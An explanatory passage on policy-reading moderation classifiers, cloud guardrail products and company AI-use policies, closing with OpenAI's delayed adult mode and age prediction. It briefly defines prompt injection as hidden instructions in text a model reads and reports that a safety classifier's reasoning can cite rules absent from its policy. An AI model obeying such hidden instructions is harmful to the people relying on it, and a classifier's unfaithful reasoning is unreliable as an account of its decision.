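A conventional classifier learns from labeled examples and never receives the written policy, so its decisions can depart from that policy. A policy-reading classifier receives the policy along with each item it judges. Its proponents argue that an organization can now write the rule it wants and have a model apply it the same day. If they are right, policies should start to include rules that drafters once narrowed or left out because they had no detector for them.

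### The retraining delay

Changing a rule that a conventional classifier enforces means labeling new examples and retraining the classifier. Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) reports that collecting and labeling the thousands, if not millions, of examples needed for each new type of content usually takes several months. Meta gave these figures while announcing a system that needed only weeks. Willner recalls that relabeling took weeks or even months, so enforcement always lagged behind policy.

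The delay is longest for rare harms. Suppose the invented bank wants to stop its chatbot from coaxing indebted customers into new loans, and 600 of every million messages do this. To find 5,000 examples, people would have to read more than eight million randomly chosen messages. A drafter who knows this has a reason to leave the rule out, even if a classifier could eventually learn it.

A company can avoid the delay by buying a fixed-category classifier, but then it has to use categories someone else chose. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single list of categories suits every product. The paper comes from Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, and points out that content about dating may be acceptable in a product for adults and inappropriate in one for children. Some of Roblox's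 own 25 categories, such as asking for donations and directing users off the platform, matter far more to Roblox than they would to a bank.

### From GPT-4 to specialized models

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described an early public version of the idea. Policy experts wrote a policy and labeled a "golden set", a small group of examples for testing whether a classifier applies the policy correctly. GPT-4 then labeled the same examples from the policy text alone. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasons, clarified the policy and tried again. OpenAI reported that this cut the time for developing a policy from months to hours. A company with a lot of content could also use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model, but would have to retrain it when the policy changed.

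The method was hard to use in practice. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) called it "quite brittle". General language models lost track of long instructions, cost too much per decision and were too slow to check content in real time. Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led the civic integrity team at Facebook, expected models that specialized in interpreting policies to solve these problems. They later founded Zentropi to build such models.

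### How a policy becomes a label

The specialized models all work in roughly the same way:

1. The organization writes a policy in ordinary language.
2. Its software puts the policy and the item to be judged into a single prompt. In the format given in Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, a fixed instruction asks for a 1 if the content meets any of the policy's criteria and a 0 if it does not.
3. The model calculates how probable each answer is. Some models first generate a passage of reasoning about how the policy applies.
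4. The organization decides what to do with the answer, such as blocking the item or sending it to a reviewer.

When the organization edits the policy, the model stays the same. The next prompt contains the edited text, which changes the probabilities.

A company might give its managers an AI writing assistant but not want it to write performance reviews that penalize people for being ill. A fixed-category classifier might check for hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and violence. None of these categories covers the company's rule, so the company would have to train its own classifier or do without one.

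The company could instead write a policy prompt. LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) provides a template for one, with sections for key terms, violations, permitted content and labeled examples. LM Studio makes software for running models on a personal computer. Filled in for this rule, a short version might read:

> **Key terms.** *Medical leave* is time off for an employee's own illness, injury or pregnancy.
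>
> **Violates (1).** Text for a performance review that gives medical leave, or work missed because of it, as a reason for a lower rating.
>
> **Does not violate (0).** Text that mentions medical leave only to explain which months a review covers. Text about absences for other reasons.
>
> **Examples.** "Dana missed two launches while recovering from surgery, so she falls below expectations." (1) "This review covers January to June because Dana was on medical leave from July." (0)

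| Invented draft | Fixed-category classifier | Correct label under the policy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Lee's pregnancy meant he had to cover for her, so I can't rate her highly" | No matching category | 1 |
| "Lee was on medical leave in May, so I have left May out" | No matching category | 0 |
| "Lee skipped four client meetings to play golf" | No matching category | 0 |
| "Lee was hard to reach all autumn, so I marked her down" | No matching category | Depends on why she was hard to reach |

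If the company later wants to protect parental leave too, it can add a few words to the definition. The last draft is hard to classify under either wording because it doesn't show whether Lee was ill. The company could add her leave records to the prompt, but it might have good reasons not to give them to a writing assistant.

LM Studio's template has spaces for three terms, five violations, five kinds of permitted content and four examples, so a completed policy would probably fill a page or two. Some models accept far longer policies. Zentropi's first model could take about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of policy and content combined, and its second takes 256,000.

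### CoPE: training on contradictions

A language model learns a rough idea of what counts as hate speech from its training text. If a company defines hate speech differently, the model may apply that idea instead of the company's definition. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model not to do this. The developers built the first version of CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) from Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

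Each training example consists of a policy, a piece of content and the correct label. In contradictory example training, the same content appears many times with different policies, and its label changes with the policy. The posts and policies in this table are invented.

| Post | Policy A forbids threats over nationality | Policy B forbids threats and insults over nationality or religion | Policy C is the same as B, without nationality |
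|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruritanians are lazy" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Let's burn down the Ruritanians' shops" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model that has memorized one label for each post will be wrong in at least one column. A model that flags whatever most people would find hateful will also be wrong, because Policy C permits even a call for arson. To get every label right, the model has to use the policy text, so it doesn't matter whether the training policies are wise, as long as they are clear and disagree with one another.

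The developers covered seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each subject they wrote a moderate policy and four variations, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects they also made three to five further versions of each policy by removing a single definition or subcategory, as Policy C does with nationality. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per subject.

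The method depends on every policy having one correct answer for every post. To get such policies, the developers used a procedure they call binocular labeling:

1. They wrote a policy by hand and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, reword it as much as possible without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labeled the same posts under both wordings.
3. The developers reviewed only the posts that had received different labels. They corrected those labels and rewrote any part of the policy that had caused the confusion.
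4. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 score above 0.9.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is low if either one is low, so a classifier can't get a good score by flagging everything or almost nothing.

Binocular labeling saves a lot of work, but if SafetyKit makes the same mistake under both wordings, the labels match and nobody reviews the post. In Diver's terms, the procedure tests whether a policy is transparent, but mostly not whether it is congruent (produces the results its author intended). It also measures the consistency of one piece of software, while the paper describes the 0.9 threshold as agreement among people. People might disagree about a policy that SafetyKit labels consistently.

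### CoPE's scores

The developers tested CoPE on posts and policies they had kept out of its training. They compared it with GPT-4o, a much larger general model that also received the policy, and with two fixed-category classifiers, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. The table gives F1 scores. A dash means the developers left a classifier out because its fixed categories did not include the subject.

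| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | LlamaGuard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside dataset) | 84% | 84% | 83% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | – | 52% |

CoPE matched or beat every other model on every test. Its lead was close to zero on Ethos, the only test in the table whose labels came from outside the project. But Ethos uses a fairly ordinary definition of hate speech, which suits fixed-category classifiers, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle an unusual rule.

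The toxicity test is better evidence that the training worked. The developers defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility toward other people in the conversation. GPT-4o found 89% of the violations, but only 64% of its flags were correct, as expected if it was using a broader definition than the policy's. For CoPE, 93% of flags were correct. In Zentropi's later tests of newer models, GPT-5.4 caught every toxic post, but only 41% of its flags were correct.

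These comparisons favor CoPE because the same team labeled the training and test data using the same procedure. CoPE may have learned the team's habits in deciding close cases as well as how to follow a policy, while GPT-4o had no chance to learn those habits. Tests by people outside Zentropi are therefore better evidence of how well the method works.

Precision in a test also doesn't carry over to a product where violations are rare. Suppose half the posts in the hate speech test broke the policy. CoPE's 89% precision and 93% recall would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 11.5% of the permitted posts. At that rate, it would raise some 115,000 false alarms on the bank's million messages. The real number would probably be far lower, since most of the bank's messages don't resemble borderline forum posts, but the bank would have to test the classifier on its own messages to find out.

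CoPE was weakest on harassment, where about three in ten of its flags were wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not say whether this was because the data were inconsistent or because harassment is inherently hard to judge. Facebook's trouble with bullying suggests the second explanation.

In May 2026 Zentropi released a second version, CoPE-B. Its average F1 across seven subjects was 81%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 52% for the fixed-category LlamaGuard 4. The first CoPE scored 80% on the same test. Gemma 4, the general model from which Zentropi built CoPE-B, scored 76% without any special training, so most of CoPE-B's ability to apply a policy seems to come from the general model. This supports the proponents' wider claim, because it suggests that policy-reading will improve as general models do.

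### gpt-oss-safeguard: reasoning before the label

OpenAI had released its own policy-reading classifiers in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they grew out of an internal tool named Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The two public versions have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Unlike CoPE, they generate reasoning before the label. A developer can read this reasoning to see where a policy went wrong, and can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high.

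The classifier's reasoning is useful for finding problems but is not a reliable record of what the policy requires. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given. If a bank showed a customer this reasoning to explain a decision, it might cite a rule that is not in its policy.

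OpenAI's hardest test gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right.

| Model | Items with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the safety training | 32.5% |

These figures look worse than they are because a single wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. If each item came with ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that got 93% of the individual labels right would get only 48% of the items right. An organization with many rules may still do better to check them one at a time, though this takes more computing. On two easier public tests, both safeguard models had F1 scores between 79% and 83%, within a few points of the general models.

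OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. This supports the view that detection shapes rules, because although an organization can write any rule and get some enforcement at once, the rules it enforces best may still be those for which it has plenty of examples.

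The models are also slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of a launch's computing power to this kind of safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner judges only that content. The system therefore misses any violation that the fast classifiers miss. If they pass on 90% of violations and Safety Reasoner recognizes 90% of those, the system catches 81%. A company with an unusual rule, such as the one about medical leave, would have no ready-made fast classifier, so it would have to build one or pay for reasoning about every draft.

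### Shieldstral: one question at a time

Newer models try to avoid that choice by giving an answer without reasoning first. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, turn every policy into a question that has a yes or no answer, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. Its prompt has three parts: an instruction that sets how strict to be, the question, and the content. The model produces one number for "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

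s = e^(yes) ÷ (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the numbers are 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88. A score above 0.5 counts as a violation, though an organization could choose a different threshold.

The developers could rewrite each harm category as a question, which let them combine many public datasets with incompatible lists of harms. They assembled about 54 million training examples. As with CoPE, the same content appears with different correct answers. For example, a message urging someone to set fire to a house while people are asleep gets a "yes" to a question about violence and a "no" to a question about a different harm. In a preliminary test on categories missing from the training data, a version trained only on public datasets found 46% of violations. Adding generated examples that contrasted similar categories raised this to 95%, although precision fell from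 91% to 76%. Blending several versions of the model raised precision to 92% but lowered the share of violations found to 86%.

In the main test of adaptability, Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Shieldstral's developers argue that the small loss is worth it because their model is about one-seventh the size and answers in a single token, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard generates a long passage of reasoning first. The difference in size matters less than it seems because gpt-oss-safeguard uses only 3.6 billion of its 21 billion parameters at each step, so the two models need roughly similar amounts of computation per token. Shieldstral needs less memory, but most of its speed advantage must come from skipping the reasoning.

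The test was also less demanding than a company's policy might be. Its categories differ by type of harm, so a typical item required the model to tell physical violence from kidnapping. The developers deliberately left out distinctions of severity, and each question was short. A high score shows that a small model can switch between categories on request, but it is weaker evidence that the model can apply a page of definitions and exceptions, where hard cases usually arise.

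A test of *SingGuard*, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, came closer to that problem. The model's developers took existing rules, widened or narrowed them or added exemptions, and relabeled the same content to match. They also wrote new rules outside its standard list. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that, even with step-by-step reasoning about each rule, the model was right 74% of the time when the rules changed in this way, compared with 65% for a general model of similar size.

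### Limits the proponents accept

Willner accepts that a rule against content that "feels creepy" may not be machine-interpretable, because the method works only for categories on which people can reasonably agree. The bank's rule that its chatbot "must not exploit a customer's anxiety" could fail for the same reason. To make it work, a drafter might list specific tactics, such as inventing a deadline or predicting financial ruin. The list would catch many bad messages but permit any tactic the drafter had not thought of.

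Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that this constraint may be valuable because it forces an organization to state its criteria instead of assuming that readers share them. Defenders of enforceable rules make much the same argument. But enforceability still affects how the rules are worded. Willner removed value judgments from Facebook's rules in 2009 so that forty reviewers would agree, and the policies used to train CoPE had to meet a similar requirement.

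Classifiers are also limited when a decision requires facts outside the text. CoPE's developers avoided policies that depended on whether a claim was true or what its author intended. Zentropi says that its newer model cannot identify misinformation unless the prompt supplies the relevant facts. This limit is partly due to missing data rather than the model itself. Facebook could in principle add two users' past messages to the prompt and restore the usual definition of bullying, which includes a history of contact and an imbalance of power, though users might not want it to.

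Someone also has to write the policy, and smaller organizations may not have anyone to do it. Willner describes drafting as the new bottleneck, and Zentropi warns that a policy tuned for its first model may need different wording for its second. OpenAI has published ready-made policies on teenage safety for gpt-oss-safeguard, and its announcement quotes a partner who says developers often start from scratch because clear, usable policies are lacking. ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools, hosts these and other "policy packs" for anyone to use. A small deployer could easily adopt a pack unchanged, much as it might once have adopted a vendor's list of harms, but the pack is in plain language, so the deployer can at least read it and change a sentence it disagrees with.

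An organization also still needs labeled examples, though far fewer than a conventional classifier requires. Without a golden set of them, it cannot tell whether the model is applying its policy or a more familiar one. ROOST reports that safety teams lack reliable benchmarks for comparing models on custom policies. For the medical leave rule, the company would have to collect or write perhaps a few hundred drafts and decide which ones break it. That might take a few days, compared with months for a conventional classifier. A company that skips this work can still put the rule in its policy, but it will not know how often the assistant breaks it.

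## Do company AI rules match what their tools detect?

Large social networks build many of their own detectors, but a bank that puts a chatbot on its website can buy them from the cloud company that hosts the model. The people who write the bank's AI policy can read the vendor's list of features before they start. If detection determines the rules, company AI policies should resemble those lists, but if law, money and values do, the policies should also contain rules that none of the listed features can check.

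### The built-in categories

Microsoft and Amazon both sell classifiers with fixed categories. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* lists four kinds of harmful content: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Bedrock Guardrails, a similar product from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has six categories. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists them as hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Microsoft has a separate category for self-harm, but Amazon does not.

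Customers can adjust both products. Microsoft's classifier grades content by severity, and the customer chooses the lowest grade to flag. In Microsoft's examples, calling someone stupid is low severity, while arguing that companies should not hire old people is medium. Bedrock's setting is instead based on the classifier's confidence, as AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains. At low strength, it blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, and at high strength it also blocks low-confidence cases. A company could try using Microsoft's setting to allow mild insults and block vicious ones. Amazon's setting would not help, because a classifier can be very confident that a mild insult is an insult.

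Both vendors also offer an accuracy check, which compares a reply with a source document and flags statements the document does not support. Microsoft calls this groundedness detection in *Azure AI Content Safety*. It does not check whether the source itself is correct, so if the bank's own list of fees is out of date, a reply that copies the wrong fee will pass.

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a free alternative that covers harmful content, attacks on the model and leaks of sensitive data. A company can turn categories on or off and change the threshold for each message it checks. Wang and Li suggest that a financial institution might focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative writing service might turn off the filter for political content.

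### Custom topics

For rules outside its built-in categories, Bedrock lets a customer define up to 30 "denied topics". AWS gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* limits each definition to 200 characters, plus up to five sample phrases of up to 100 characters each. The definition should describe a subject, not give an instruction, and it must not contain exceptions.

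The ban on exceptions would matter to the invented bank, whose original rule forbade harmful financial advice. Suppose the bank also wants its chatbot to explain what a bond is. It cannot add this to the definition as an exception, and the filter might well block the harmless explanation, because one of AWS's sample phrases for investment advice is a question about whether stocks are better than bonds. The bank could instead define the topic as "recommendations to buy, sell or hold a particular investment". That fits easily and needs no exception, but it is close to the narrow rule the bank adopted earlier and again leaves out the loans. A second topic could cover encouraging people to borrow, but a filter that receives only the conversation may lack information about which customers are already in debt.

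Microsoft's *Custom categories* allows a definition of up to 1,000 characters but requires at least 50 examples of violations, and training the classifier can take several hours. This is far less work than collecting the thousands of examples Meta once needed, partly because a language model expands the customer's set of examples. But each user can have only three categories, so a company with ten unusual rules would have to choose three to enforce this way. The categories also work only in English.

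Limits like these are the most direct way a product could influence a company's wording, but they apply to the text in the product's settings, which need not be the company's policy. Reddit's moderators kept one text for users and another for AutoMod. The bank could likewise write a page of rules for its staff and a separate 200-character text for its filter. The product's limits would affect the policy only if the bank wanted the two texts to match.

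### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention software, which existed long before chatbots, looks for sensitive information that is about to leave a company. Microsoft's version, Purview, recognizes card numbers, passport numbers, social security numbers and any other patterns a company defines. Such formats are easy to detect accurately. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others by a fixed formula, so a program can rule out about nine in ten random strings of the right length. Microsoft says Purview can warn or stop an employee who tries to paste a card number into ChatGPT on a company's Windows computer. A related tool looks for harassment and threats in what employees type to AI systems.

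Trade secrets have no standard format, so a company that wants to protect secret source code can define its own patterns or label the files that contain it. It can then stop Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, from using files with certain labels. As with PhotoDNA, the tool relies on a judgment that a person has already made.

The employees in this table are invented, but the limits are those that Microsoft documents for Copilot.

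| What an employee does | What the software can do |
|---|---|
| Types a customer's card number into a prompt | Recognize the number and block the prompt |
| Attaches a spreadsheet of card numbers to a prompt | Nothing, because it does not scan files uploaded this way |
| Asks for a summary of a stored file labeled "Highly Confidential" | Keep the file's contents out of the answer |
| Types "We're closing the Leeds office in March" | Nothing, unless the company has defined a pattern that matches |

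A company can have the software without enforcing anything with it. Microsoft's default policy for Copilot prompts, for example, starts in simulation mode, which records matches without blocking them.

### How many companies have a policy

Many companies have no AI policy to compare with these products. ISACA, a professional body for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, polled more than 3,400 of them for its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). It found that 38% of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025 and 15% in 2024. Another 30% had a limited policy, and 25% had none. Since the respondents write and check policies for a living, their employers are probably more likely than most to have one.

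The British government's technology department, DSIT, asked a narrower question of a representative sample. Its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% had cyber security practices to manage AI's risks, or about 7% of all businesses. A practice could be a written rule, a technical control or both. Only 30% of all businesses monitored their users for any purpose, so few can have been checking what employees typed into chatbots.

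None of these figures measures how many companies enforce an AI policy with software. That number matters because a company that has no detector cannot have fitted its rules to one, although it may have copied them from a company that did.

### What the policies contain

One large collection of company AI guidelines is hard to use as evidence of companies' rules. In *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry*, Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) gathered guidelines and statements from 160 companies in 14 industries and looked for the words that distinguished one industry's documents from another's. Where a company had published no policy, they accepted press interviews with its executives. Their list therefore includes an article about a founder who warned of turmoil from AI and another about a Brazilian bank's good prospects. Word counts also cannot separate rules from promotion, since "data" can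 appear both in a ban on sharing customer records and in a plan to analyze more of them.

*IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents the same collection as a dataset of 104,565 words, or about 650 per company. The researchers replaced companies that had no guidelines with others, so the collection cannot show how common any rule is.

*Wording Matters* (2026), a study of universities, used a better method. Researchers first identified nine recurring rules about students' use of generative AI in 20 policies from ten randomly chosen institutions. They labeled 432 examples by hand, then used AI to help label the rest. They found a rule making students answerable for inaccurate, biased or unethical AI output at 98 institutions, and a rule against giving AI systems confidential information at 92. The first rule was slightly more common, although data-loss software was built for the second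 and no product can detect whether a student has thought about an answer before submitting it. However, universities grade students on their work, so they have a reason to insist on responsibility that a company may not share.

The two rules also appear together in a sample policy for businesses. Zywave's *Generative artificial intelligence usage policy sample* (2026), from a company that sells software to the insurance industry, requires employees to use only approved AI tools, enter only public and nonsensitive information, and review the output for accuracy. Existing policies on ethics and discrimination still apply. A template shows what a vendor thinks companies want, not what they have adopted. But a small company could easily copy it without considering which of its rules software could check.

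*AI usage policies revisited* (2025), from the American law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that some companies also require employees to tell a supervisor when they have used AI, and that a client may have to agree before AI-generated text goes into its work. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey about using ChatGPT at work, compared 121 people whose employers had no policy on it with 103 whose employers did. Its questionnaire listed possible restrictions, including access for certain departments only, compulsory training, and limits on how confidential a document may be and on sharing the output. Data-loss software could help enforce the limit on confidential documents, but it cannot detect whether an employee has understood the training.

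### Eleven software companies

Interviews give a better idea of why companies choose their rules. For *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations*, Khojah, Mohamad, Erlenhov and two co-authors (2026) interviewed managers at 11 companies that develop software, eight of them in Sweden. Each manager had authority to make or influence decisions about chatbots. The researchers gave the companies pseudonyms and grouped the managers' answers into themes.

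Every policy restricted what data employees could share with a chatbot, and most companies stressed that someone must review AI-generated code and documents. The managers traced their rules to regulation, intellectual property, customer data and company culture. Three companies relied on ISO 27001, an information security standard that requires an organization to sort its data by sensitivity.

Two of the companies made opposite decisions about source code. AeroCo, in aviation, considers its code its main asset and tries to keep it secret. EyeCo, which makes eye-tracking technology, lets an AI coding tool index a large part of its code because the tool works better with more context. Khojah and colleagues explain that some companies guard the data they have collected more closely than their code because the data is more valuable to them. Both companies could have bought the same data-loss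 software, but their rules differ because they have different assets to protect.

Companies enforced their rules mostly through training. ITServeCo, a large IT services company in India, repeated its training every six months and also used a firewall to block outside chatbots. Other companies had clear restrictions but admitted that they had limited control over which tools their engineers chose. Most companies communicated their policy by word of mouth, email or a general announcement, often as a single instruction not to share confidential information.

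In a few companies, the rule influenced the choice of tool. Carmakers and aviation companies forbade employees from using chatbots to write code for their products. To be able to check compliance, they preferred chatbots that they hosted themselves or whose license gave them access to employees' prompts. They stored the prompts in case they needed them but did not actively monitor them. AeroCo went further and built a chatbot that does not let developers upload documents, so it has no uploads to detect.

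None of the managers said they included a rule because software could enforce it. They said their policies did not cover copyright because the problem had not come up yet. But these are the accounts of 11 managers, most of them in one country, and a manager may find it more natural to cite the law than to admit that a rule was too hard to check.

### Comparing the rules with the tools

The middle column is based on the interviews by Khojah and colleagues, with additions from Zywave and Morgan Lewis. "None described" means the interview study does not mention such a rule. The last column, except for the firewall, is based on Microsoft's and Amazon's documentation.

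| Rule | In workplace AI policies? | Can standard tools detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep personal data out of prompts | Yes, widely | Yes, if the data has a fixed format |
| Keep confidential code out of prompts | In some; others allow sharing | Partly, with file labels and custom patterns |
| Use only approved AI tools | Yes | Yes, a firewall can block the others |
| Have a person review the output | Yes, widely | No |
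| Make sure the output is accurate | Yes | Partly, by comparing it with a source document |
| Disclose the use of AI | In some | No |
| Treat people fairly | Through training and existing discrimination policies | Only discriminatory language |
| No hateful content | None described; conduct policies may cover it | Yes |
| No encouragement of self-harm | None described | Yes at Microsoft; no separate category at Amazon |
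| No medical or legal advice | None described | Only with a custom topic |
| No manipulation of customers | None described | No |

Guardrail vendors mostly use the word "manipulation" for attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text the model reads. A bank worried that its chatbot might exploit customers' fears would not find a built-in category for that.

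The workplace rules omit hate and self-harm, although vendors offer ready-made classifiers for both. This counts against the idea that companies copied their rules from product lists, but there is a simpler explanation. The interviews were about engineers who use chatbots to write code and emails, and a company that already forbids harassment has little need to forbid it again for AI use. A policy for a public-facing chatbot would probably say more about hate, self-harm and medical advice. Such a policy could match Microsoft's four categories much more closely, and the workplace studies cannot rule that out.

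### Discrimination and toxic content

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what large companies worry about. It draws on 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 of the next 900. A language model coded passages for 24 kinds of AI risk, and people checked every result.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
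|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% |
| False information | 16% |
| Toxic content | 9% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% |

Companies acknowledged discrimination more than four times as often as toxic content, although toxic content is much easier to detect. Microsoft's "Hate and Fairness" category covers language that attacks or demeans people, but a program can rank older applicants below younger ones without producing any such language. To find this unfairness, a company would have to compare results across many applicants, which a filter that reads one message at a time cannot do.

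Companies that develop general-purpose AI models presumably have better detectors than most, and they acknowledged toxic content more often than other companies. But 11 of the 13 such companies in the top 100 also acknowledged discrimination. The sample included only publicly traded developers.

We would expect a high figure for discrimination if law guided companies, since many countries forbid it in hiring and lending. But the figure is weak evidence about rules, because a company can mention a risk in its annual report without writing a rule about it. Companies may also say little about toxic content because they believe their filters already deal with it. Saeri and colleagues hoped to link each risk to the measures a company took against it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure, but they rarely gave enough detail to do this.

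### Why rules about data match the software

Rules about personal data are common, and data-loss software is good at finding card numbers. More than most rules, these fit the view that what software can detect determines which rules companies write, but privacy law would produce them without any software. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can face a large fine for mishandling customer data regardless of how it leaked, and managers in the interviews mentioned fines, lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

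A shared security standard, rather than the limits of detection, could also explain why confidentiality rules match file labels. A company that follows ISO 27001 sorts its data into levels such as public, internal and confidential. Its AI policy can then refer to those levels, and its detection software can read them.

These rules cover more than the software can detect. A rule written for data-loss software to enforce would forbid employees to type card numbers, passport numbers and other listed formats. The companies in the interviews instead told employees not to share confidential information, which covers the unannounced closure of the Leeds office and the spreadsheet attached to a prompt. At companies that discipline people only for what such software finds, the software's list of patterns may be the real rule and the broad wording may be for show. This cannot be true of a company that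 relies on training alone.

The requirement to use only approved tools is stronger evidence that detection shapes company rules. Both people and software can check whether a tool is on an approved list, whereas employees would disagree about which tools are "safe," and no firewall could apply a rule that depended on that judgment. But a company may have another motive for the requirement. Providers of free chatbots can often train their models on customers' conversations, while a paid license may prevent this, so a company that has bought a license wants its employees to use it.

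### Check the output before use

A requirement to review AI output is the clearest exception to the idea that companies leave out of their rules what they cannot detect. An employee who checks a report for ten minutes may submit exactly the same text as one who skims it for ten seconds. Software could record how long the document was open, but not whether the employee thought about it.

Companies can still enforce the requirement after something goes wrong. If a report with an invented figure reaches a client, the company can ask who approved it and hold that person responsible. Like other standards, the requirement takes almost no effort to write and none to apply until someone complains, which may be one reason it is so common.

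Weak detection may even be the reason the requirement exists. If software could reliably find every error in a chatbot's output, a company would have less need to make employees look for them. If weak detection is the reason, the lack of a detector led the company to add a rule, though it usually keeps a rule out.

### What would settle the question

No study appears to have tested whether detection tools change the AI rules companies write. The studies of policy texts do not record which tools each company owned, and the product documentation does not show what customers wrote in their policies. The interviews come closest, but the researchers asked how companies make policies in general and did not ask managers whether a better detector would have changed a clause.

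Researchers could test whether companies copy their vendor's list of categories by comparing customers of different products. Microsoft has a self-harm category and Amazon does not, so copying should make Microsoft's customers more likely to have a written rule about self-harm. The companies compared would need to be similar, because a health service that already had such a rule might choose Microsoft for that reason. Dated drafts of the rules would be better evidence. If a company shortened its definition of investment advice to fewer than 200 characters and removed the exceptions in the month it began using Bedrock, law and values would be poor explanations for the change.

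## Permissions that waited for a classifier

Companies rarely publish dated drafts of their AI rules, but they sometimes announce that they will allow something once a classifier is good enough. Such an announcement gives a date and a reason, so it is close to direct evidence that detection affects what a company permits. OpenAI made one about erotica in ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one about releasing new models.

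### Erotica for verified adults

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully". *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), a critical press release from the office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, quotes the post. Altman said OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of caution about users' mental health. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages.

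An erotic story can be the same whether the person asking for it is 15 or 40, so a classifier that is given only the story cannot apply an adults-only rule. To apply one, OpenAI needed a classifier that separates adults' accounts from minors'.

The new "adult mode" did not launch in December. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that she now expected it in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company wanted to get better at age prediction first. According to Briefly's *ChatGPT's 'adult mode' is expected to debut in Q1 2026*, OpenAI was testing its age-prediction classifier in certain countries to see whether it could identify teenagers "and not mis-identify adults". Of OpenAI's statements about the delays, these link them most directly to a classifier.

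The classifier began rolling out on January 20. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals it uses: how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time, and the user's stated age. If the classifier estimates that someone may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces their exposure to material such as gore, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. It does the same when the estimate is uncertain. An adult restricted by mistake can have the restrictions removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

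Adult mode still did not appear. In early March OpenAI postponed it to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users", according to a statement in *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide). Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, reported that the feature still had no launch date.

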